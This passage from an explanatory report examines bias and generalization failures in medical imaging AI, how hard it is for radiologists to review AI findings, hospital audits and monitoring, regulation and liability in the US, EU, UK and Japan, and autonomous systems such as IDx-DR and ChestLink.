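Smaller tests also found that models did worse on outside data. *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis* reports that performance outside ADNI was quite high but somewhat lower than within it. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports that ADNI-trained models did worse on two outside collections, although retraining parts of the model on half of one collection recovered some of the loss. The outside data differed in more than the patients, because they lacked some of the scans and test results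 that the model normally used.

*ConvNeXt–KAN* (2026) reports a much larger drop for a model trained on OASIS, a different dementia dataset. The model's accuracy in sorting scans into four stages fell from 94.5% to 61.6% on outside data. However, the outside set was only 292 images from Kaggle, a website where users share data, so this is weak evidence about hospital patients.

Adding people from an under-represented group to the training data does not always have the expected effect. Petersen and colleagues trained two models on ADNI scans, varying the share of women in the training set from none to all. One was a simple formula based on age, head size and the volumes of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. The other was a deep-learning model that used the whole MRI.

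With more women in its training set, the deep-learning model became more accurate for both women and men at predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's. The researchers suggest that differences in how the disease develops may make women's scans more useful for training, but they did not test this. The formula performed about equally well whatever the mix of women and men, and better overall than the deep-learning model.

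These results are compatible with those of Achara and colleagues. Petersen's team kept the share of people with Alzheimer's constant while changing the share of women. Achara's team made sex predictive of the diagnosis, and the model performed worse when that relationship became misleading. Developers therefore need to check the proportion of each demographic group that is ill, as well as the group's size.

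### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

Developers can try to remove bias during training, for instance by giving more weight to images from a small group or by penalising the model for using features that reveal a patient's race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods on chest X-rays. An uncorrected model's miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between adults under 40 and people over 80. The best corrections closed this gap on X-rays from the same source as the training images, with little loss of overall accuracy.

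A model that is fair to different groups of patients on its original data may be less fair on X-rays from other places. Researchers examined 16 combinations of an X-ray finding and a patient characteristic. In five of them, the models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness on the original data was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. One model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared men and women at nearly the same rate on the Stanford data, but on X-rays from Boston it wrongly cleared women 3.2 percentage points more often than men.

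The models that stayed fairest were generally those whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics. Yang and colleagues caution that removing this information is not always right, because sex, for example, is a risk factor for breast cancer. Closing the gap in error rates between groups could also make the same score correspond to a different probability of disease in each group.

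Another possible correction is to set a separate threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that small groups provide too little data to set one accurately, and that race has no clear boundaries. Equalizing error rates might also require deliberately making the model worse for one group, which would be hard to justify to those patients.

The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on both images and text, using the Boston chest X-rays. The model wrongly called ill patients healthy at rates that differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Programs that draft reports use this general kind of model. If they leave out findings more often for one group, the drafts for that group will still read as fluently as the rest.

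### Can a reviewer notice?

A radiologist can correct some of the individual errors that biased data cause. She may see that an outline is wrong, or know that the software is not meant for children. Brady and colleagues point out that people understand context and can recognise when a result does not fit the patient. They add that fatigue and staff shortages may make people more likely to accept such a result.

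Recognising a pattern is much harder. Suppose the program from the start of this section reads 2,000 scans, and 200 of the patients have the disease. It misses the disease in 18 people in the larger group and 8 in the smaller one. If the radiologists catch 30% of these misses, they will notice about five in the larger group and two in the smaller. Two misses in 2,000 scans would not look like bias, especially if two different radiologists found them.

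Reviewers cannot detect some biases by looking at the image. According to the review of lung-nodule software, AI can recognise race from images in which people cannot, so people cannot tell from those images whether the AI is discriminating. An unsuitable reference population is just as hard to spot. The 72-year-old woman's radiologist could confirm that the outlines of her hippocampi were correct and the volume was plausible, and still report a misleading percentile.

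The reviewer may also share the model's bias. If the radiologists whose reports trained the model overlooked mild brain shrinkage in some patients, a reviewer who overlooks it in the same kinds of patients will probably agree with the model, and the agreement would look like confirmation. An amyloid test or several years of follow-up could expose the mistake because neither depends on how the radiologist reads the MRI.

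### Testing before use

Brady and colleagues recommend measuring the software's accuracy in the population it will serve before clinicians start using it. One way is to run it in shadow mode, where it analyses the hospital's scans but nobody treating the patients sees the results. The Royal College of Radiologists describes such an audit for collapsed lungs. Staff compare the AI findings with the radiologists' reports, and an expert examines the X-rays where the two disagree.

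The audit also measures how many cases the AI could add:

Enhanced detection rate = true cases the AI found but the report missed ÷ all confirmed cases

If there were 100 confirmed collapsed lungs and the AI found six that the radiologists had missed, the rate would be 6%. But the audit counts the AI and the report as correct when they agree, so it cannot find errors that they share. The College says the comparison should ideally be with pathology results or the patient's final outcome, which matters most if the training labels came from similar radiologists.

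A hospital could test volumetry with old scans of local people whose memory stayed normal for several years afterwards. About 5% of them should fall below the 5th percentile. If 25 out of 200 did, instead of about ten, the reference population would probably be unsuitable. The hospital could repeat the check for people of different backgrounds if it had enough scans.

A hospital often has too few scans to measure how well an AI tool works for a smaller group of patients. If a group makes up a tenth of patients and a tenth of that group has the disease, the hospital needs about 20,000 scans to include 200 ill people from the group. The College leaves large analyses of bias mainly to manufacturers and encourages hospitals to contribute through national or multicentre projects. It suggests asking suppliers for results by sex, age, ethnicity and deprivation, though it accepts that they may not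 have complete data. Hospitals should also ask how many ill people each result is based on, because a sensitivity of 60% from 20 ill patients is far less certain than the same figure from 200.

### Monitoring after deployment

Testing before use cannot show how the software will perform after a scanner upgrade or a change in the patients whom doctors refer. The Royal College of Radiologists asks each department to put a named person in charge of monitoring, list the software versions in use, and regularly compare AI findings with a reference standard. Departments should track how often radiologists disagree with the software and look for repeated errors, such as a type of abnormality it keeps missing. They should also watch for changes in the patients' ages or in how common the disease is.

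Full audits take time, so the College suggests tracking simpler warning signs between them, such as the share of scans that the software flags. Staff who tracked that share would have noticed the faulty mammography threshold within days. In the College's example for collapsed lungs, disagreement rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, so staff review the affected cases and monitor more closely until they understand the cause.

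An overall disagreement rate, like an overall sensitivity, can hide a problem in one group of patients. If disagreement stayed at 3% for nine-tenths of patients but rose to 23% for the rest, the overall rate would be only 5%. Yang and colleagues therefore want hospitals to continuously monitor performance and patient outcomes for each group. Disagreement rates alone would not be enough, because they stay low when the radiologist and the software make the same mistake.

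If monitoring reveals a problem, the hospital can ask the manufacturer to adjust the threshold or retrain the model. Until the manufacturer does so, radiologists could read the affected group's scans without the software. Either correction would need a new test on the hospital's own patients, with separate results for each group, since a change that helps one group can make the software worse for another.

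## What do the law and professional liability require?

Most of the checks described so far are professional advice, which a hospital is free to ignore. The legal duties come from four kinds of rule. Device law limits the uses for which a manufacturer may sell its software. Rules on medical practice restrict who may interpret an image. Data protection law gives patients a right against certain automated decisions, and AI law requires manufacturers to build software that people can oversee. None of these rules requires a person to check every AI finding in every kind of scan, so whether someone must check the findings for a particular patient depends on the country, the type of image and the use for which the manufacturer sold the software.

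### What US manufacturers may sell

The FDA does not order radiologists to review AI findings. It authorises a device for an intended use, meaning a particular task, group of users and group of patients, and most software that looks for disease falls into a class whose definition already includes a human reader. CustomsMobile's *Title 21* reproduces the definitions from the Code of Federal Regulations:

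| Class of software | Section of Title 21 | Words on the human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: characterises lesions that may be cancer | 892.2060 | Decisions "are made by the clinical user" |
| Detection: marks suspicious places | 892.2070 | "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist" |
| Triage: alerts clinicians to urgent scans | 892.2080 | "does not remove cases from a reading queue" |
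| Detection and diagnosis combined | 892.2090 | "not intended as a replacement for a complete clinician's review" |

Only the detection class names a radiologist. In the diagnosis class, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* leaves decisions to a "clinical user", who could be another kind of doctor. Triage software is not allowed to mark the place on the image that caused the alert, and ordinary reading "remains the default option for all cases". A company would need a different authorisation for triage software that takes normal scans off the radiologist's list.

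The classes also determine what evidence manufacturers collect. Manufacturers of detection and diagnosis software must show that it improves its users' performance. Those of triage software must show that it works as triage, for example by getting urgent scans read sooner. Manufacturers also submit data on the software's accuracy on its own, but clearance in any of these classes is not a finding that the software could be used without a human reader.

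The FDA treats volumetry software differently. In June 2026 it created a class, 892.2055, for machine-learning software that measures images and that the manufacturer plans to update. The class definition does not mention review by a clinician. Instead, the manufacturer must describe the intended user, the expertise needed to use the software safely, and the situations in which it may fail. Older measurement software often falls under 892.2050, which covers image processing "for the purposes of interpretation by a trained practitioner". The wording about review is therefore weaker for software that reports a hippocampal volume percentile than for software that marks findings on a mammogram, although the percentile may be harder to check.

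All these definitions bind the manufacturer. Federal law leaves doctors free to use a legally marketed device for other purposes in treating their own patients, so a hospital that let triage software clear scans would not necessarily break the device rules. But the FDA would not have reviewed that use, and an injured patient's lawyer would point this out.

### Who may interpret an image

US law directly regulates who can interpret mammograms. eCFR's *Quality standards* requires "all physicians interpreting mammograms" to have a medical licence, 60 hours of education in mammography and, in most cases, 240 supervised readings in the six months before they qualify. After that they must read at least 960 examinations every two years. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) defines an interpreting physician as "a licensed physician who interprets mammograms". The written report must carry that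 physician's name, so a clinic could not lawfully issue one from software alone.

The rule sets much looser requirements for how the physician reads. It requires only one qualified reader. Examinations count toward the 960 whether or not AI marks were on the screen, so the rule keeps readers in practice but doesn't ensure that they can still read without AI.

No equivalent federal rule covers brain MRI. The restriction comes instead from state laws that allow only licensed people to practice medicine. Interpreting a patient's scan to reach a diagnosis is practicing medicine in the ordinary sense, but legislators wrote most of these laws before software could do it.

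### Software that reads the report instead of the image

Some software works from the radiologist's text and not from the image, and Congress exempted part of this software from device law in 2016. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA (2026) lists the four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse a medical image, must work from medical information such as reports and guidelines, must offer recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it.

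The FDA's guidance is not binding, but it shows which software the agency intends to apply its device rules to. In one example, software proposes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, based on the diagnosis, age, other illnesses and preferences, and a clinician revises and finalises the plan. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software. If the same software also analyses a PET scan, it remains under FDA oversight, however carefully the neurologist checks the plan.

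In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey that another example in the guidance reverses the FDA's 2022 position. Software may now summarise a radiologist's written findings and include a specific diagnostic recommendation, provided a professional reviews, revises and finalises the summary. Lotter warned that the professional might miss a wrong recommendation. In the earlier experiment with brain MRI reports, some radiologists did change correct diagnoses for the worse.

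For these programs, human review takes the place of FDA review, so it matters whether the clinician can really do it. The FDA accepts that automation bias gets worse when time is short, and it does not exempt software for urgent decisions. The American College of Radiology notes that online services that interpret medical images directly for consumers also generally remain under FDA oversight.

### Two petitions to the FDA

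On 22 October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to loosen the rules for the four classes in the table. Companies normally have to file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), before selling a device in these classes. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket review*, the proposal would have let any manufacturer with at least one cleared device of this kind launch a similar one without another 510(k). In return, the manufacturer would have had to monitor the product after sale, give users more information and sell it only to facilities with suitable training.

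Harrison.ai argued that the existing process keeps useful software from patients. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the company's claim that manufacturers often sell a reduced version of their product in the United States. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says AI assists with only about 1% of U.S. diagnostic radiology tasks.

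The FDA denied the petition to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review on 1 April 2026. Most of the comments it had received opposed the petition. RSNA called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful, though it accepted that the problems the petition raised were real. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that one clearance does not prove that a company can develop the next device well, because marking a lesion and scoring a lesion that the user has already found need different tests. It also objected that manufacturers would have judged the risks of their own products and decided what monitoring was proportionate, with no way for the FDA to evaluate those plans. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency doubted whether monitoring after sale could replace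 review before it.

The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that harmful changes in the software are "readily detected by users, licensed radiologists, through visual examination" or routine testing. A radiologist often cannot know that the software is wrong about a particular patient until after the misdiagnosis, and telling a true mark from a false one on a screening mammogram may require a biopsy. This fits the experiments in which readers missed many of the software's mistakes.

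Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) filed under one product code for such software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. The agency cites this as evidence that experienced manufacturers still make mistakes, while Harrison.ai cites it as a sign that the agency expects too much. The hold rate alone doesn't show which is right, because a hold could result from a dangerous flaw or a missing table.

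Harrison.ai now favours letting manufacturers rely mainly on tests of the software alone instead of expensive reader studies, arguing that clinicians routinely verify AI recommendations. But a reader study is the test that would show whether they do. The company's other argument, that these studies often do not resemble ordinary clinical work, is stronger.

AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation* describes a second, opposing petition from August 2026, in which Mosaic Clinical Technologies asked the FDA to clarify when vision-language models are medical devices. Mosaic argues that a model designed, trained and marketed to analyse diagnostic images is a device even if a hospital adjusts it further before use, and that its developer cannot use doctors' freedom to practise medicine to avoid regulation. Mosaic also warns of biased training data and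 a lack of standard validation, and wants the FDA to divide responsibility among developers, distributors and hospitals.

These concerns are reasonable, but Mosaic also has a commercial interest in them, because its subsidiary Cognita would benefit if competitors had to put their drafting models through FDA review too.

Harrison.ai wanted less review of the software before sale, with radiologists still reading the images, and Mosaic wanted the FDA to review more software. Neither company's petition asked for AI to read images alone.

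### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from what the manufacturer says the product is for. A company may sell a device only if it is safe and performs as intended when people use it "in accordance with its intended purpose". Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess any product in class IIa or above. The regulation has no general requirement for a clinician to confirm each result, and independent bodies have already certified software to read some images alone.

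The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need this independent assessment. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

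The AI Act's oversight duties do not bind imaging software yet. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly. If legislators adopt that change, the oversight requirements would reach imaging software only through further rules made under device law.

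The wording of Article 14 suggests that a person need not review every image. It requires a system that people can oversee, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Mentioning levels of autonomy would make little sense if a human had to confirm every result. Legislators stated the requirement explicitly where they wanted each result confirmed. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it.

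The other side can point to the words "in any particular situation" in Article 14. If software reports a chest X-ray as normal and nobody opens it, nobody can override that result. A hospital would have to argue that it oversees the system as a whole, by auditing samples, monitoring the share of scans the software clears and switching it off when something goes wrong. Such oversight would probably satisfy Article 14 for a low-risk task backed by strong evidence, but it would be much harder to defend for a new dementia diagnosis, where errors may take years to appear. No court has had to decide this because the duties do not apply yet.

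The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to giving individual patients a right to human review. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An AI result that ends a patient's investigation for cancer could well count as such a decision. Article 22 would not normally cover a percentile that a radiologist and a neurologist both consider, because the software has not made the decision.

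A decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful and come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose radiologist approved every AI result within seconds might be making automated decisions.

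Article 22's exceptions are narrower for health data. With suitable safeguards, a hospital could rely on the patient's explicit consent or on a law that serves a substantial public interest. A national screening programme with its own legislation could therefore use autonomous reading, but a clinic without such a law would need each patient's explicit consent.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

British law is strictest for imaging that uses radiation. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require the employer, such as a hospital trust, to ensure that staff record a "clinical evaluation of the outcome of each exposure". The evaluation is a practical task for an "operator", a person who has adequate training and whom the employer has entitled to do it. The operator may be a radiographer instead of a doctor. A program probably could not be a trained and entitled person,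 so a chest X-ray or CT scan seems to need a human evaluation even if the software finds nothing. The regulations do not specify how long the person must spend looking at the image.

MRI and ultrasound fall outside these rules because they do not use ionising radiation. If the 72-year-old woman were a patient in Britain, the radiation rules would require a recorded clinical evaluation of her amyloid PET scan but not of her MRI, regardless of which scan is harder for software to read. The EU's 2013 radiation directive similarly makes clinical evaluation of the outcome part of a health professional's responsibility for each exposure.

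Britain has also rewritten its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and keeps the stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

Japan puts the duty on the doctor whatever kind of image is involved. Article 17 of its Medical Practitioners' Act reserves medical practice for doctors. In December 2018, the health ministry advised that a doctor who uses AI still makes the diagnosis and bears responsibility for the final decision. This rule is simpler than the American system because it does not change with the software's class. It also leaves less room for autonomous reading, since a regulator's approval of the software would not make it a doctor under the Act.

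### When the review fails

Suppose a patient taking lecanemab has a monitoring MRI. The software marks no swelling, the radiologist agrees, and the neurologist gives the next dose. But swelling is visible on the scan, and the patient has a seizure. In most legal systems, to succeed in a negligence claim against the radiologist, she has to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonably competent one and that this caused the harm. The software's mistake is not a defence in itself, though it may help to show that the swelling was hard to see. The court still asks what a careful radiologist would have seen in the images.

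The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence and may also be at fault itself, for example if it used the software on patients it wasn't cleared for or ignored repeated missed cases. A claim against the manufacturer is harder because the patient would have to prove that the product was defective, not just wrong in her case. The manufacturer could also reply that it sold the software on the condition that a clinician decided, so a safeguard for patients can also help the manufacturer defend itself against their claims.

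Patients can still sue the manufacturer in some cases. The US Supreme Court has held that federal law generally blocks such claims when the device has full premarket approval, but it has allowed them when the device reached the market through a 510(k), as most imaging AI has. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court may presume a defect if the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer also owes the patient the same amount even if someone else, such as the radiologist, contributed to the harm.

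Now suppose the software did mark the swelling and the radiologist wrongly dismissed it as an artefact. A wrong decision is not automatically negligent, and if competent radiologists could have read that area either way, the patient's negligence claim should fail. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that US law generally protects doctors who follow the standard of care, even when they reject AI advice that would have led to a better outcome. They expect this to encourage doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do, which wastes its value when the AI is right and the doctor is wrong.

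The standard of care can change as the software improves. One American way of thinking about negligence, from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent:

Skipping the precaution is negligent if its cost < probability of harm × size of harm

Under a cost-benefit test of negligence, if checking an AI result costs $20 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing $100,000 of harm, the expected benefit is $100 and skipping the check is negligent. If the software were ten times as reliable, the expected benefit would fall to $10 and skipping the check would be reasonable. Courts in malpractice cases more often ask what competent doctors do, so a radiologist could not safely rely on this calculation while colleagues still checked every scan. But if most hospitals stopped checking a certain kind of result, the legal standard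 could change to permit that.

### How jurors might see it

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affects views of a radiologist's liability in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They gave 1,334 US adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist's mistake stayed the same, and only the information about AI changed. The figures are the shares of participants who sided with the patient:

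| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for overruling a correct AI finding, while the AI's agreement gave no clear protection. Each group had only about 130 people, so differences of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be chance. The differences between "AI missed it too" and "did not use AI" were that small in both cases, as were both effects of giving the AI's error rates in the cancer case. In the brain-bleed case, however, telling participants how often the AI's positive results were wrong removed the extra blame for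 overruling it.

These participants read a summary on their own, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating as a jury would. Few malpractice claims reach a jury, but lawyers settle cases according to what they think a jury would do, so the results still give radiologists a reason to follow up marks they believe are false. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment had already said they would feel obliged to do so. Patients would then have more unnecessary scans and biopsies. Radiologists might also prefer not to create a record of rejected AI findings, even though hospitals need such records to spot faulty software.

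The experiment suggests giving courts the software's error rates as a remedy. These rates would have to come from patients like the one in the case, and a hospital that never measured them would have none to show the jury.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has a broader objection to making the reviewer answer for the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

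She draws on accidents outside medicine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a command to close a valve, not that the valve had closed. The operators thought it was shut while coolant escaped. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who rarely flew by hand at that altitude, had to take over, and all 228 people on board died. Official and public accounts focused heavily on the errors of the operators and pilots, though others had designed the panel and decided how much practice the pilots had.

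Some radiologists are in a similar position. If the hospital shows a radiologist only a percentile and hides the outlines, she cannot find the measurement error she will be responsible for. A senior doctor with only minutes to check each report did not choose that workload. Taib's readers missed cancers with the AI that they had found without it, so working with the AI had made them worse at the task the law expects of them.

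The comparison is weaker where the reviewer has real control. A radiologist can usually open the images and read them without help, whereas the pilots had only minutes to understand their situation. Liability also gives her a reason to look carefully, and an injured patient needs somebody to be held responsible for the harm. In many hospitals, the employer or an insurer pays the damages, though the doctor's reputation may still suffer and her licence may be at risk. Elish based her argument on a few prominent accidents, which can show that blame is sometimes misplaced but not how often.

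In 2019 the American Medical Association, the largest body representing US doctors, adopted a policy that would tie liability more closely to control. Under the policy, developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for misdiagnoses that the system itself causes, and insure themselves against it. An organisation that requires doctors to use AI in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk should also be liable. For example, a hospital that made its radiologists sign AI drafts too quickly to check them could not leave the liability with them. Legislatures don't have to follow the policy.

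## Where does AI already report images without a human reader?

When the American Medical Association adopted its policy on autonomous AI in 2019, one product of that kind was already on sale. The FDA had authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, in 2018 to examine photographs of the retina. Two companies have since obtained European certificates for software that reports images with no radiologist reading them: Oxipit in 2022 for chest X-rays, and Vara in 2026 for mammograms. Each authorisation limits the software to one question:

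| Product | Whose images | What the software may settle alone | What happens to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of eye damage from it | No more than mild damage, so screen again in 12 months | An eye specialist examines the patient |
| ChestLink (Oxipit) | Patients having a chest X-ray | The X-ray is normal | A radiologist reads the X-ray |
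| Vara | Women in organised breast screening | The mammogram is clearly normal | At least one radiologist reads the mammogram |

ChestLink and Vara's software perform rule-out triage: they report clearly normal images without a human reader and send all others to one. IDx-DR issues both negative and positive results without a human reader, but a positive result only refers the patient to a specialist, who makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment.

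### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). The AI system IDx-DR lets patients have this examination at their family doctor's office.

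A member of the office staff takes two photographs of each eye. One part of the software checks their focus, exposure and coverage within seconds and prompts staff to retake them if necessary. After repeated failures, it recommends drops to widen the pupils. Another part checks separately for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, then combines the findings into a single result. According to the trade magazine CLP, the result is either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months.

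The trial enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites. The researchers compared IDx-DR with a stricter examination than the software itself could perform. Expert photographers took three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with scans of its thickness, and a specialist centre graded them. These were the results for the 819 people with complete data, graded from the photographs:

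| IDx-DR's result | More than mild retinopathy | None or mild |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Screen again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA, although the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8%. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory test, probably in part because the reference graders in that test had only the same photographs as the software.

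The software missed the disease in 25 people and recommended that they come back in a year. It referred all 16 people with the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow, so its mistakes were mostly in patients for whom waiting was less risky. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. None of those specialists examined the patients in this trial, and Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, so the comparison is only suggestive.

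A specialist might also notice diseases the software does not look for. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR referred only five of them. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* (2018) warns patients not to rely on the device to detect any other disease.

### IDx-DR in ordinary use

In the trial, the software produced a result for 96% of the people whose eyes the specialist centre could grade. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) at a German diabetes hospital received a grade. Staff could not obtain images from 92 patients, and the software rejected the images of another 228.

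The hospital did not use drops to widen the pupils, and its staff could not retake images that the software had rejected. That explains much of the difference, since nearly a quarter of the patients in the trial had needed drops. The patients whose images the software rejected were older, with an average age of 61, compared with 46 for those whose images it graded. Staff could not obtain images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. The people who most needed a result were therefore among the least likely to get one, and autonomous screening is safe for them only if somebody makes sure they see a specialist.

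When the software gave a grade, it agreed with an eye specialist's examination 54.2% of the time. It rated the disease too severe in 41.0% of patients and too mild in 4.8%. Some of the overgrading would not have changed whether the patient was referred, because no retinopathy and mild retinopathy both fall below the American threshold for referral. The rest would have led to unnecessary specialist appointments, which is much less dangerous than missing disease.

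Another study, *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, followed 1,350 patients screened between January 2021 and January 2023. The software found no retinopathy in 795 of them, and two retinal specialists agreed with that finding in every case. But the specialists judged the same photographs as the software, so they too would have missed any disease outside the frame.

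The software's measured performance also depends on how disease is defined. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch test in which the software's sensitivity for retinopathy that needed referral was 91% under one grading system and 68% under another. A clinic needs to know which definition a manufacturer used before comparing its figures with anyone else's.

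The strongest argument for IDx-DR may be that it reaches people who would otherwise go unexamined. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised eye-screening completion among young people with diabetes to 100%. If a specialist detected 95% of cases but only half of patients attended, 47.5% of all cases would be found. Software that examined everyone and detected 87% of cases would do far better, provided the people it referred kept their appointments.

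The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer also assumes liability for the result by contract, in place of the clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. Imaging Technology News reports that the company bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. The arrangement makes sense because the family doctor who orders the test usually could not have read the photographs. The manufacturer can afford it only because it can estimate how often the software fails at its one task. Courts would still decide whether an injured patient wins a claim.

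The manufacturer says more than 1,000 clinics have the system. Its competitors include EyeArt, which received FDA clearance in 2020, and AEYE-DS, another autonomous system. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients.

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink removes chest X-rays from the radiologist's worklist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Its maker, Oxipit, claims that the software identifies normal X-rays with 99.9% sensitivity, which presumably means that it leaves 999 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays for a radiologist to read.

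Independent researchers have found somewhat lower figures for software of this type. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with sensitivities above 99% and specificities of 28% to 67%, without naming the products. Specificity determines how much work the software saves. At 28%, the software clears 28 of every 100 normal X-rays, and radiologists still read the other 72.

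The risk to a patient whose X-ray the software clears also depends on where the software is used. Suppose it has 99% sensitivity and reads 1,000 X-rays at each of two places. At a clinic for family doctors' patients, 700 are normal, while at a hospital where most patients are seriously ill, only 300 are.

| | Cleared at 28% specificity | Cleared at 67% specificity | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
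|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, 700 normal | 199 | 472 | 3 |
| Hospital, 300 normal | 91 | 208 | 7 |

Rule-out triage works best where most people are healthy. At the lower specificity, 1.5% of the X-rays cleared at the clinic are abnormal, compared with 7.7% at the hospital. The hospital would save less than half as much reading as the clinic and miss more than twice as many abnormal X-rays.

The number of misses does not show how serious they are, since an old scar and an early lung cancer would each count as one miss. A 2024 study in *Radiology*, described in Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025), found that AI excluded disease on chest X-rays very accurately but that its mistakes were potentially more serious than those of radiologists.

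Researchers also disagree about what counts as a normal chest X-ray. Some include only X-rays with no abnormalities, while others also accept minor or long-standing changes that need no treatment. The looser definition lets the software clear more X-rays. A patient with a normal X-ray may still need further tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan. Someone who knows why the doctor ordered the X-ray has to decide whether to do one.

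Once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that the software clears, a hospital can no longer audit the software by comparing its results with their reports. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. If the share that were abnormal rose from its usual 1% to 2%, radiologists would have to read about 400 to distinguish the change from chance.

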